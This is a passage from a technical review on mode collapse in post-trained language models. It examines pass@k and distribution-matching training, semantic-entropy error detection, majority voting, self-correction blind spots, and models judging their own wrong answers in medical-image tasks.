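where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The advantage of a successful set is (1 − R̄)/√(R̄(1 − R̄)), and each answer gets the average advantage of the sets that contain it. For eight answers and k = 4, the formulas give:

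| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO: right / wrong answer | Pass@4 training: right / wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 0.52 / −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.12 / −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.77 / −1.29 | 0 / 0 |

GRPO keeps training the model on a problem it already solves half the time, while pass@4 training has almost stopped by then. Once five answers are right, every set of four contains a success, so pass@4 training on that problem stops. This preserves variety mainly by limiting further training on solved problems, much as recommended in the overtraining account. The method doesn't compare the answers with each other or reward them for being different.

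The researchers applied the method to a model that had already gone through ordinary RLVR. Pass@k, which had stayed nearly flat under ordinary training, kept rising, and pass@1 did not fall. After further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are much larger but now old, on a set of logic puzzles.

### Matching a spread of good answers

Distribution matching acts on the probabilities within a group. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame GRPO's narrowing on the "mode-seeking" direction of the KL divergence, the explanation that GX-Chen and colleagues dispute. Their method, DMPO, sets a target probability for each answer in the group:

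p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

With two right and two wrong answers and α = 0.5, the target p_i is 44% for each right answer and 6% for each wrong one. The method calculates the model's own preferences, q_i, by applying softmax to the answers' average log-probabilities per token. It then adds the mean of (p_i − q_i)² to the GRPO loss, so the loss increases if the model strongly prefers one right answer to another.

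The researchers tested DMPO on optimization problems such as finding a short route through many cities, where valid solutions are plentiful but good ones are rare. Measured by how close the solutions came to the best known quality, DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems, against 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems with images, against 38.4% for GRPO. Mathematical reasoning improved by 2.0%. These results show that DMPO led to better solutions, which is only indirect evidence that the solutions were more varied.

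The method also protects less variety than its name suggests. It can only balance answers that appear in the group, so it doesn't help an approach to the problem that the model never samples. It also averages log-probability over tokens, which can hide very large differences in how likely the model is to write each answer. If two 500-token answers differ by 0.02 in average log-probability, their q values are almost equal, but the model is about 22,000 times as likely to write one as the other.

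In *ROAM-GRPO*, Duan and Thomson (2026) explicitly ask the model for different methods. When it solves a training problem in enough of its attempts, they show it one of its own solutions and ask for another that uses a different method. If a second model judges the new solution sound and distinct, they train the first model on it. When they introduced this procedure partway through training, Qwen3.5-2B reached a best pass@16 of 46.0% on hard Omni-MATH problems, compared with 41.3% with GRPO. The results fluctuated between checkpoints, and using the procedure from the start lowered pass@1 considerably. On MATH problems, a judge model counted an average of 0.25 more distinct correct methods per problem than with GRPO. The procedure works only if the model can still produce another valid method on request after ordinary training has led it to favor one.

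## When every sample gives the same wrong answer

If a factual question has one right answer and a model's samples disagree, some of them must be wrong. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, and several methods for catching a model's errors rely on it. Training that narrows the range of answers can remove this warning without correcting the errors.

### Disagreement as a warning

Semantic entropy, the best-known of these methods, is the entropy of a model's sampled answers over clusters of answers that mean the same thing. *HalluScan* (2026) estimates each cluster's probability as the share of answers in it. With natural logarithms, ten answers in one cluster score 0, an even split between two clusters scores 0.69, and ten answers with different meanings score 2.30. A high score suggests that the model is guessing.

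A second, smaller model usually sorts the answers into clusters. It puts two answers in the same cluster if it judges that each implies the other, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes.

All this assumes that consistent answers are more likely to be right, a premise that *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) states explicitly. *HalluScan* goes further and treats low entropy as a sign that an answer is based on fact. The self-consistent errors defined by Tan and colleagues violate this assumption because they have zero entropy but are wrong.

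### Why a constant score cannot rank answers

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often a model's samples all agree. In the main experiment, Qwen3-14B answered each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, ten times at a temperature of 1. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster. In a smaller run with five samples on each of 50 questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the share only from 42% to 38%.

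Researchers usually grade an error detector by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every wrong answer is paired with every right answer, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

On the single-cluster questions, every answer has a semantic entropy of zero, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.500. This follows from the choice of questions, though Liu presents it as a result. It would hold whether the model got nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong. The informative figure is semantic entropy's AUROC on all 790 questions, which was 0.548, barely better than chance.

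Ten matching answers also don't prove that the model never gives a different one. An answer with a probability of 7% is missing from ten samples about half the time.

### How much token entropy adds

Liu's alternative needs only one answer. It averages the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over that answer, so the score can differ between questions even when all the samples for each question are the same. Its AUROC was 0.603 on the single-cluster questions and 0.599 on all the questions.

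Token entropy is a weak signal of error. Given one right and one wrong answer, it scores the wrong one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 12 of 24 question categories, the model tended to be more certain when it was wrong. A check on 200 questions found that token entropy did not significantly improve error prediction beyond answer length alone. Liu also combined token entropy with two other signals and had the system decline the half of 401 questions that looked most uncertain, which raised accuracy on the rest from 55.1% to 61.0%.

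Results were better on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the highest token entropy in a solution had an AUROC of 0.724. But solution length alone had an AUROC of 0.849, because failed attempts tend to be long.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) also argues that semantic entropy fails in some cases, and replaces it with a quantity calculated from the model's raw token scores. Liu reports that this improves the AUROC by about 13% when all samples fall in one cluster, which would raise it from 0.500 to about 0.565.

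Liu also ran a test closer to self-critique, asking the model whether its own answer was true. On TruthfulQA, the model said "True" for 89.7% of its answers. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.427, below the chance level of 0.5, which means it was slightly more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. On GSM8K, the AUROC was better than chance, at 0.608. The TruthfulQA result is clear evidence of poor self-critique, but it covers all the questions together. Attributing it to mode collapse would require comparing the single-cluster questions with the others.

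### What counts as the same answer

The 40% figure depends heavily on how the answers are sorted into clusters, and Liu's main method compares their characters rather than their meanings. It breaks each answer into pairs of adjacent characters and calculates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pairs that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. Answers with a similarity of at least 0.4 go into the same cluster. "It is safe to eat" and "It is not safe to eat" have a similarity of 16/19, or 0.84, so this method would count them as the same answer.

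Liu tried two other methods, and on 200 of the questions the three disagree by a factor of about ten:

| How the answers are compared | Questions with a single cluster |
|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings, similarity of at least 0.85 | 71.5% |
| Shared character pairs, similarity of at least 0.4 | 28.5% |
| Each answer implies the other | 6.0% to 9.0% |

Liu argues, with some justification, that the last method is too strict. Two answers can agree that swallowed watermelon seeds are harmless and still not imply each other, because each adds its own details. But embeddings are too lenient, because they can miss disagreement. On 30 questions where all the answers fell into a single embedding cluster, only 19% of the answer pairs implied each other.

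A second embedding model also produced a single cluster on most questions, although the two models' cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.033). Liu takes this as independent confirmation, but it is at least as likely to mean that the method can't identify which questions have collapsed.

The strict method's result is another problem for the paper's argument. The method left more than 90% of the questions with several clusters, so few scores were tied at zero, yet its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.51. Ties can't explain that failure. Either the clusters were mostly noise, or disagreement is a weak predictor of errors on questions like these.

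The single-cluster share also depends on the threshold used within each method. A stricter threshold can only split clusters, so the share must fall as the threshold rises. In the paper's appendix, it falls from 59% at a Jaccard threshold of 0.2 to 28.7% at 0.6, and from 95.5% at an embedding threshold of 0.70 to 18.0% at 0.95. The main text instead reports that the Jaccard share rises from 28% at 0.3 to 55% at 0.5, which is impossible for this method.

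Answer length has an equally large effect. The main experiment cut answers off at 40 tokens, or about 27 words. When Liu raised the limit on 50 of the questions, the single-cluster share by Jaccard fell from 32% at 40 tokens to 10% at 100 and 8% at 200. Some of that drop comes only from wording, because longer answers can differ in more details. With Mistral-7B, a 200-token limit and clustering by embeddings, the share was 33.5%. In a related test with the same model and limit, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.625 with Jaccard clusters and 0.639 with the implication method, no worse than token entropy did on Qwen3-14B.

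The safest reading is that tuned models often give ten very similar short answers. The share of questions on which all ten answers mean the same thing could be well below or well above 40%.

### Before and after tuning

Comparing base and tuned models on the same measure is more reliable than using any single rate. On the same 200 questions, Qwen3-14B's base version gave a single cluster on 1.0% and its tuned version on 28.5%. The base model's ten answers formed 9.26 clusters on average, compared with 3.58 after tuning. Both figures use Jaccard, so some of the difference may lie in phrasing, since a base model that words the same claim in ten ways would look very diverse.

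Other families changed much less:

| Model | Single-cluster share | Average clusters out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Zephyr (Mistral-7B with SFT and DPO) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.5% | 9.31 |

After SFT, DPO and RLVR, Tulu 3 had almost as many clusters as its base model, which had 9.46, so post-training doesn't have to make short factual answers uniform. Mistral-7B's result is less clear, because it was 1.0% by Jaccard but 78% and 92% with the two embedding models on 50 questions. Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, although SFT and DPO each removed about 0.6 clusters in Zephyr.

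These figures come from one researcher's preprint and from models compressed to 4 bits per weight. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, graded the answers, and its grades matched TruthfulQA's reference answers on 77% of the clear cases. Grading errors affect the AUROCs but not the cluster counts.

### When a vote makes things worse

Majority voting depends on the same assumption as semantic entropy, that the answer a model gives most often is usually right. With two options and three independent votes, the majority is right if all three votes are right or exactly two are:

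P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each vote is right 60% of the time, a majority of three independent votes is right 64.8% of the time (0.216 + 0.432). If each vote is right 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 35.2% (0.064 + 0.288). Adding more votes moves accuracy further in the same direction, to about 79% and 21% with 15 votes. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy would stay at 50% however many votes each question got, because the gains and losses would cancel.

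TruthfulQA contains many questions of the second kind. The results that Karouzos and colleagues report for Olmo 3 show a vote over 16 answers lowering accuracy in every version they tested, including these four:

| Model | First answer right | Vote of 16 right | Average distance between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0% | 8.6% | 0.353 |
| RL-Zero, trained on code | 12.2% | 8.2% | 0.348 |
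| Think | 8.6% | 6.9% | 0.075 |
| Instruct | 8.1% | 8.0% | 0.115 |

Karouzos and colleagues explain this by saying that the model settles confidently on the misconception and that collapse then amplifies the error. The data fit the first claim better than the second. The base model had not collapsed, but it lost about as much from voting as Think did. The largest drop, 4 points, was in a model that had kept nearly all of the base model's variety. Voting can change the result only if the samples differ, so a fully collapsed model would neither gain nor lose. Voting is harmful when a wrong answer comes up more often than the right one, which can happen before any post-training.

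At least one of the base model's 16 answers was right on 28.5% of the questions, so the right answer was often present but outvoted. For Think the figure was 19.3%, which left fewer questions where voting or a critic could select a right answer.

The drops are small, about 11 of 817 questions for the base model and about one for Instruct. The accuracies are also far below the 54.6% that Qwen3-14B got from Liu's more lenient judge, which suggests the scoring here was strict. Still, the result differs sharply from GSM8K, where the same kind of vote raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points.

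### How many samples ten samples are worth

The voting formula assumes that the votes are independent. If any two of n votes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where σ² is the variance of one vote. The average of m independent votes has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

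n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This formula comes from survey research, where people in the same household or town tend to give similar answers. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, applied it to the programs that grade answers during reinforcement learning. These programs make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct fraction because of how the model wrote it. Across 24,998 groups of eight answers, the correlation between grading mistakes in the same group was 0.530. Eight grades were therefore worth 8/(1 + 7 × 0.530), or 1.70 independent ones. Adding more answers would hardly help, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.89 here.

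Xin measured the grader's errors and not the model's, so 0.530 shouldn't be read as the correlation between a model's wrong answers. The study does point to where such a correlation comes from. Separate samples on one question are independent draws from the same distribution. The correlation appears when one pools questions of different difficulty, because the samples tend to be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones. If p is the model's chance of being right on a question and p̄ is its average over all questions, then

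ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

In a completely collapsed model, p is 0 or 1 on every question, so ρ equals 1 and multiple samples provide no more information than one. Votes from other models can add information, but less than their number suggests, because different models share many of their errors.

### What agreement is evidence of

Agreement among samples is direct evidence of one thing, that the model gives most of its probability to that answer. Whether the answer is also more likely to be right depends on how often the model agrees with itself when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

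odds of being right after agreement = odds before × P(agreement | right) / P(agreement | wrong)

Liu's published figures are enough for a rough estimate of this ratio. Let a be the share of right answers that belong to single-cluster questions, and b the same share for wrong answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.572 on the questions with several clusters. For all questions, pairs within the single-cluster group count half, and a pair counts in full if only its right answer belongs to that group, so

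0.548 = ½ab + a(1 − b) + 0.572(1 − a)(1 − b)

Of the answers, 54.6% were right, and 40% of the questions had a single cluster, which gives 0.546a + 0.454b = 0.40. The solution is a = 0.42 and b = 0.38. Unanimous answers were therefore right about 57% of the time and the others about 53%, so on these questions ten matching answers were almost no evidence of being right. The uncertainty in the overall AUROC alone would allow anything from about 53% to 62% for the unanimous answers.

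TruthfulQA is an extreme case because its questions were chosen to be ones that many people get wrong. In one of Liu's examples of full agreement, the samples all give the correct answer about watermelon seeds. In another, from a set of ordinary search queries, they agree on which language Cubans speak. On arithmetic problems, mistakes tend to scatter over many wrong results, and the large gain from voting on GSM8K shows that they did so in Olmo 3's base model. On such problems, several samples with the same result are good evidence that it is correct.

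Agreement among samples is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when a model's wrong answers vary than when training data or raters favor one particular mistake. A developer can estimate how strong this evidence is for a given model by sampling its answers to similar questions with known answers. The same estimate applies when a model checks its answer by solving the question again and gets the same result. If the question involves a popular misconception, the second answer adds little evidence that the first is correct.

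## The same error in the user's words and in the model's own

If a model makes the same error in every sample, solving the question again cannot expose it. Several 2023 papers reported large gains from instead showing a model its own answer and asking it to look for mistakes. Later work traced much of the gain to hidden outside help, and also found a cause of weak self-critique that has little to do with mode collapse.

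### Reviews with and without the right answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again with the review in view, for up to two rounds. Earlier experiments of this kind had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model only ever revised answers that were wrong. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both ways on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

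| Model and test | First answer | Reviews that stop at a right answer | Two reviews without outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The reviews may contribute little even to the gains made with outside help. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If a model were told only that its answer was wrong, and then tried two of the other four options at random, it would find the right one half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

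The losses without help vary in size. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, and its right answers on GSM8K fell from 191 to 178. No prompt produced a gain, but the wording affected the size of the loss. GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 points on GSM8K after one review with the default prompt, but only half a point, or one question, when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain.

When asked to review its answers on CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 lost almost half its accuracy because it replaced right answers with wrong ones, whereas a collapsed model would have kept its first answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant and that asking for a review biases the model toward picking another one. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, but when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one than corrected a wrong one.

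Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticized each other's solutions also did worse on GSM8K than a majority vote. The copies scored 83.0% after nine responses in total, while a vote over nine separate responses scored 88.2%.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A review can fail because the model doesn't find the mistake or because it can't repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. For four of the five, people without special expertise marked the first faulty step and agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth.

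Models did much worse than the people. GPT-4, the best of the five, identified the step with the mistake, or correctly reported none, in 52.9% of the solutions. Its accuracy also varied widely by task. When it reasoned about each step before judging it, it scored 90.7% on shuffled objects and 10.3% on logical deduction. Checking every step separately gives a model more chances to report a mistake that isn't there, and accuracy on solutions without mistakes fell as the number of checks rose.

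The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake and had it rewrite the solution from that step on. Between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers became right, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the step was chosen at random. Up to 11% of the right answers became wrong, but most tasks had only 45 right answers.

GPT-4 was examining another model's work in this test, so commitment to its own answer cannot explain why it missed mistakes. But the rewriting experiment does show some sign of narrowing. PaLM 2 often repeated the same faulty step, even at a temperature of 1, and Tyen and colleagues had to draw up to eight samples to get a different one. The model could often produce a better step, but it needed outside information to rule out the faulty one.

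These results come from older models. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, concludes that self-correction works with reliable external feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeats the mistake-finding test with reasoning models and reports an emerging ability to find and correct errors. Conventional models had done poorly on all five tasks.

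### One error, two speakers

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates missing knowledge from unused knowledge by showing a model the same mistake in two places. Suppose the question is 1 + 1 and the mistake is "The answer is 3." In one version, the user's message contains both the question and the mistake, and the model replies. In the other, the mistake is the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The two versions differ only in the position of the marker that opens the model's turn.

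Tsui measures how often the model ends up at the right answer in each version and defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 30% of the errors in its own turn and 85% of those in the user's message has a blind spot of 1 − 0.30/0.85, or 65%. Because the measure is relative, a model that recovers from few errors in either place can still have a large blind spot. On the hardest set of errors, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 2.0% of those in its own turn and 18.1% of those in the user's message, which gives a blind spot of 89%.

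The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- SCLI5 has 286 wrong answers to trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake. A second model confirmed that the mistake led to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder problems, with genuine mistakes that a language model had made.

Tsui tested 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. They ran at a temperature of 0, and another model graded the results. The average blind spot was 64.5%. The average accuracies show where it comes from:

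| Set of errors | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models differed greatly in how often they recovered from trivial errors in their own turn. Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of them, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off recovered from 0.4%, or one out of 286. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had smaller but substantial blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. The gap also appeared outside mathematics, on some of the PaLM 2 solutions that Tyen and colleagues collected. On the shuffled-object puzzles, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 99.6% of the time when the mistake was in the user's message and 9.6% of the time when it was in the model's own turn.

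The comparison shows that the models could reach the right answer, but not that they noticed the mistake in the user's message, because a model that ignored the mistake and solved the question afresh would score just as well. The two versions also differ in where the mistake falls in the conversation. When it is in the user's message, the model starts a new turn and has to write something, much as it would in a fresh session, but when it is in the model's own turn, the model may already have given a complete answer and can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of position, and limits the claim accordingly.

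### What closes the gap

The proposed cause is the supervised fine-tuning data. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in several public datasets. In five ordinary fine-tuning sets, the typical example contained none. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170. The examples in those two sets are also much longer, and "However" need not introduce a correction, so the counts exaggerate the contrast. But models trained only on polished answers get few examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it.

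To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of written reasoning that contained corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Part of that reduction is an artifact of the ratio, because accuracy with the error in the user's message fell on two of the three sets, including a drop from 65.2% to 55.6% on GSM8K-SC. Most of the reduction is real, since accuracy on GSM8K-SC with the error in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so the training probably changed how the model responds to a mistake more than it changed its mathematical knowledge.

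The experiment shows that such examples can remove the gap, but not that their absence caused it. All 14 models had already been post-trained, and a base model might have the same blind spot, since finished text of any kind tends to leave out the mistakes its author corrected.

The second remedy is to add the word "Wait" after the mistake and let the model continue. It needs no training, and it reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the two mathematics sets. Reasoning models often write such words unprompted. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 averaged 90.2% over the three sets, close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

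"Wait" stops the model from ending its turn and also suggests that something is wrong. That suggestion is always correct here, because every item in the benchmark contains a mistake. The results therefore measure only how often a model repairs wrong answers, which Yang and colleagues call the critique score, and not how often "Wait" would lead it to abandon a right answer, which was the problem in Huang and colleagues' reviews. If a model starts at 90% accuracy and repairs 80% of its wrong answers after "Wait", its overall accuracy still falls if more than about 9% of its right answers change to wrong ones.

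Tsui also intervened inside the network. As a model reads a text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers. Let h_model be that list at the last token of a mistake in the model's turn and h_user the list for the same mistake in the user's message. Their average difference over N examples is

d = (1/N) Σ (h_model − h_user)

Steering the model by subtracting a multiple of d while it processes a mistake in its own turn moves its internal state toward the one it would have if the user had written the mistake. Subtracting three times d raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size left accuracy at 1.9%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to zero. For Llama, d also worked on the other two sets, although it came from GSM8K-SC alone.

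This is causal evidence that the model's representation of who is speaking affects whether it corrects a mistake. Steering closed less than half of the gap for Llama, which reached 65.2% when the mistake was in the user's message. Qwen2.5-7B, the only other model in the experiment, rose from 19.0% to 31.4%, compared with 89.5% when the mistake was in the user's message. Stronger steering helped Qwen further on GSM8K-SC but worsened Llama's results on the trivial questions. "Wait" hardly moved either model's internal state along d, so it must work mainly in some other way.

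### A mathematical account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to derive the blind spot from how errors spread through a model's internal states. If h_t is the state at step t, the matrix J_t = ∂h_t/∂h_(t−1) describes how a small disturbance passes from one step to the next. The product of these matrices over T steps describes how it passes through the whole text. Let s be the spectral radius of that product, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If s is below 1, disturbances die out when the product is applied repeatedly.

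The paper's main theorem is that a model has a blind spot if and only if s ≥ 1. Another theorem concerns words such as "Wait". If κ is the relative size of the change that the word makes to the internal state, the word restores self-correction if and only if

κ > (1 − s)/(1 + s)

The proof treats a mistake in the user's message as fixed text and a mistake by the model as a disturbance that grows, but it does not justify the difference. Once a model has written a token, that token is also fixed text, and the same network processes it. Because s does not depend on who wrote the mistake, it cannot explain why the speaker matters.

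The condition for "Wait" is also unsound. Petrova and Vejsiu derive κ < (1 − s)/(1 + s), then reverse the inequality without a valid reason. Their theory predicts a blind spot only when s ≥ 1, where the threshold is zero or negative and they call it vacuous. To reproduce the 89.3% reduction, they set s to 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, well below their value of 0.243 for "Wait". But under their main theorem, there is no blind spot to reduce at s = 0.95.

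The reported measurements are also inconsistent. The paper gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models, the same figure that Tsui obtained from 14 different ones. Elsewhere it lists the four individually at 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. The causes that Tsui tested directly are still better supported.

### Why an inserted error is not a collapsed answer

The trivial errors in Self-Correction Bench are ones a competent model would almost never make itself. Asked for 1 + 1, such a model puts nearly all its probability on 2, but the experimenter writes 3 into its reply. When Qwen3-14B lets such a mistake stand, collapse onto a wrong answer can't be the reason, because its distribution is concentrated on the right one. That concentration ought to make the mistake easier to notice.

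The same holds, less strictly, for the school mathematics problems. In most cases, the model gave the right answer when the mistake was moved to the user's message or one word was added after it, so it had the knowledge but had not used it. Simhi and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from ignorance, though here a change of speaker produced it instead of a change of instructions.

These models can evidently give varied answers to questions and still habitually do the same thing after a mistake. In Tsui's example, a model whose reply already contains a wrong sum ends its turn without correcting it. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K-SC only from 1.9% to 2.5%, so corrections were rare among its samples as well as in its most likely continuations.

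The remedy also fits poorly with the claim that narrowing weakens self-critique. Olmo 3's Think models lost most of their variety while learning from the written reasoning of two teacher models. The same kind of training also taught Llama-3.1-8B to recover from mistakes in its own turn. The two studies used different models and neither measured both effects, but together they suggest that one kind of training can narrow a model's answers and make it better at correcting them.

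### Models that recover unprompted

The blind spot is a matter of degree. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, emphasize how often models do recover. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered a detail, such as a decimal point, an arithmetic operator or a key phrase, and the first model continued from the altered text without any request to check it. The researchers repeated the test with openings that a different model had written. These are the results for five of the models on GSM8K:

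| Model | Undisturbed | Own opening, altered | Another model's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Silver and colleagues' results differ from Tsui's less than the two titles suggest. On GSM8K-SC, Llama 3.3 70B recovered from 27.5% of the mistakes in its own turn and Qwen 2.5 72B from 58.0%. Silver and colleagues compare recovery with zero and find it surprisingly common, while Tsui compares it with the same model's recovery when the user makes the mistake. Both find that small models seldom recover and that reasoning models usually do better. Silver and colleagues also altered the solution early, before the model had given a final answer, which left it more room to correct the mistake.

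For most of the models, it made little difference who had written the opening. The exception is QwQ, an early reasoning model, which recovered from 66.4% of the alterations to its own openings but only 24.0% of those to another model's. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ started checking itself only when the text so far was in its usual style, a weakness DeepSeek-R1 did not have. QwQ's behavior is more evidence that self-correction depends on habits that the preceding text may or may not trigger.

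### Errors the models made themselves

In both benchmarks, someone other than the model chose the mistakes. This lets Tsui rule out ignorance, but it also excludes the errors that matter most for mode collapse, those to which the model itself gives a high probability. Tsui therefore ran a smaller test on errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made on their own. A blind spot can't be calculated for these errors, because the models had by definition left them uncorrected in their own turn. The test instead measured how many the models would correct if the same text appeared in the user's message.

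The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and the kind of question. The samples are small. At the low end, Llama-3.1-8B corrected about 6 of 138 mathematical errors, and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 4 of 76 factual ones, with a confidence interval extending almost to zero. Leaving out the hardest competition problems raised the rate on one mathematics benchmark to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

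Presenting a model's own error as the user's does little to help the model correct it. Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer for 57.6% of the PRM800K-SC problems when the user's message contained another model's genuine mistake, but for only 6.4% of its own mathematical errors.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even this modest claim needs care, because a model can correct an error without catching it. Suppose it ignores the text in the user's message and solves the question again. If p̄ is its average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between its samples on the same question, the chance that a fresh attempt puts an error right is

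P(right on the second attempt | wrong on the first) = p̄ (1 − ρ)

A model that solves half the questions 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time has an accuracy of 50% and a ρ of 0.81, so a second attempt would correct 9.5% of its errors. That rate is within the range Tsui observed, even though the second attempt involves no self-critique.

The 89% or more of errors that the models failed to correct could reflect missing knowledge, knowledge that needed a different prompt or more room to reason, or a collapsed answer that the model repeats whoever seems to be speaking. The formula can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because ρ is high both when a model cannot solve the hard questions and when training has collapsed its answers to them. But the uncorrected errors do show that attributing an error to the user is not a general fix for weak self-critique.

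Sampling many answers to each of these questions from both the tuned model and its base model would narrow the possibilities. Silver and colleagues propose another experiment, in which the researcher would still control the mistake by inserting it. The inserted text would be a wrong continuation that has a high probability under the model, rather than an arbitrary mistake. Comparing how well the model recovers from likely and unlikely mistakes would directly test whether it is worse at criticizing answers it is more likely to give.

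## Whether a model accepts its own wrong answers more readily than another model's

Tsui attributed the same mistake to different speakers. To test whether a model is lenient toward the errors it is prone to make, an experiment must instead keep the speaker fixed and vary which model made the mistake. *Verification Mirage* does this with questions about medical images, such as what a scan shows or on which side a finding lies. Six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six, including its own.

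The models made each judgment in a new session that contained only the image, the question and the proposed answer, and did not identify the answer's author. If a model overlooked its own errors only because they appeared in its own turn, it would now accept them no more readily than another model's. If it still accepts them more readily, the cause must be the answers themselves, probably because they match what the model would say. This design comes closer than the earlier ones to testing whether a model is bad at criticizing answers to which it assigns a high probability.

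### Lenient judges and persuasive errors

The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. These rates alone do not show that a model favours its own answers, because it may accept nearly every answer it judges, or its wrong answers may be ones that any model would accept.

A model can accept its own errors more often than another model's without favouring itself. In a hypothetical example, model A accepts 80% of its own errors and 67% of model B's, while B accepts 50% of A's errors and 33% of its own. As odds (acceptances divided by rejections), A's figures are 4 for its own errors and 2 for B's, and B's are 1 for A's errors and 0.5 for its own. A's odds are four times B's for either model's errors, so A is the more lenient judge. Both judges' odds are twice as high for A's errors as for B's, so A's errors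 are more persuasive. These two differences explain all four figures. If A instead accepted 92% of its own errors, the odds would be about 12, three times what leniency and persuasiveness explain.

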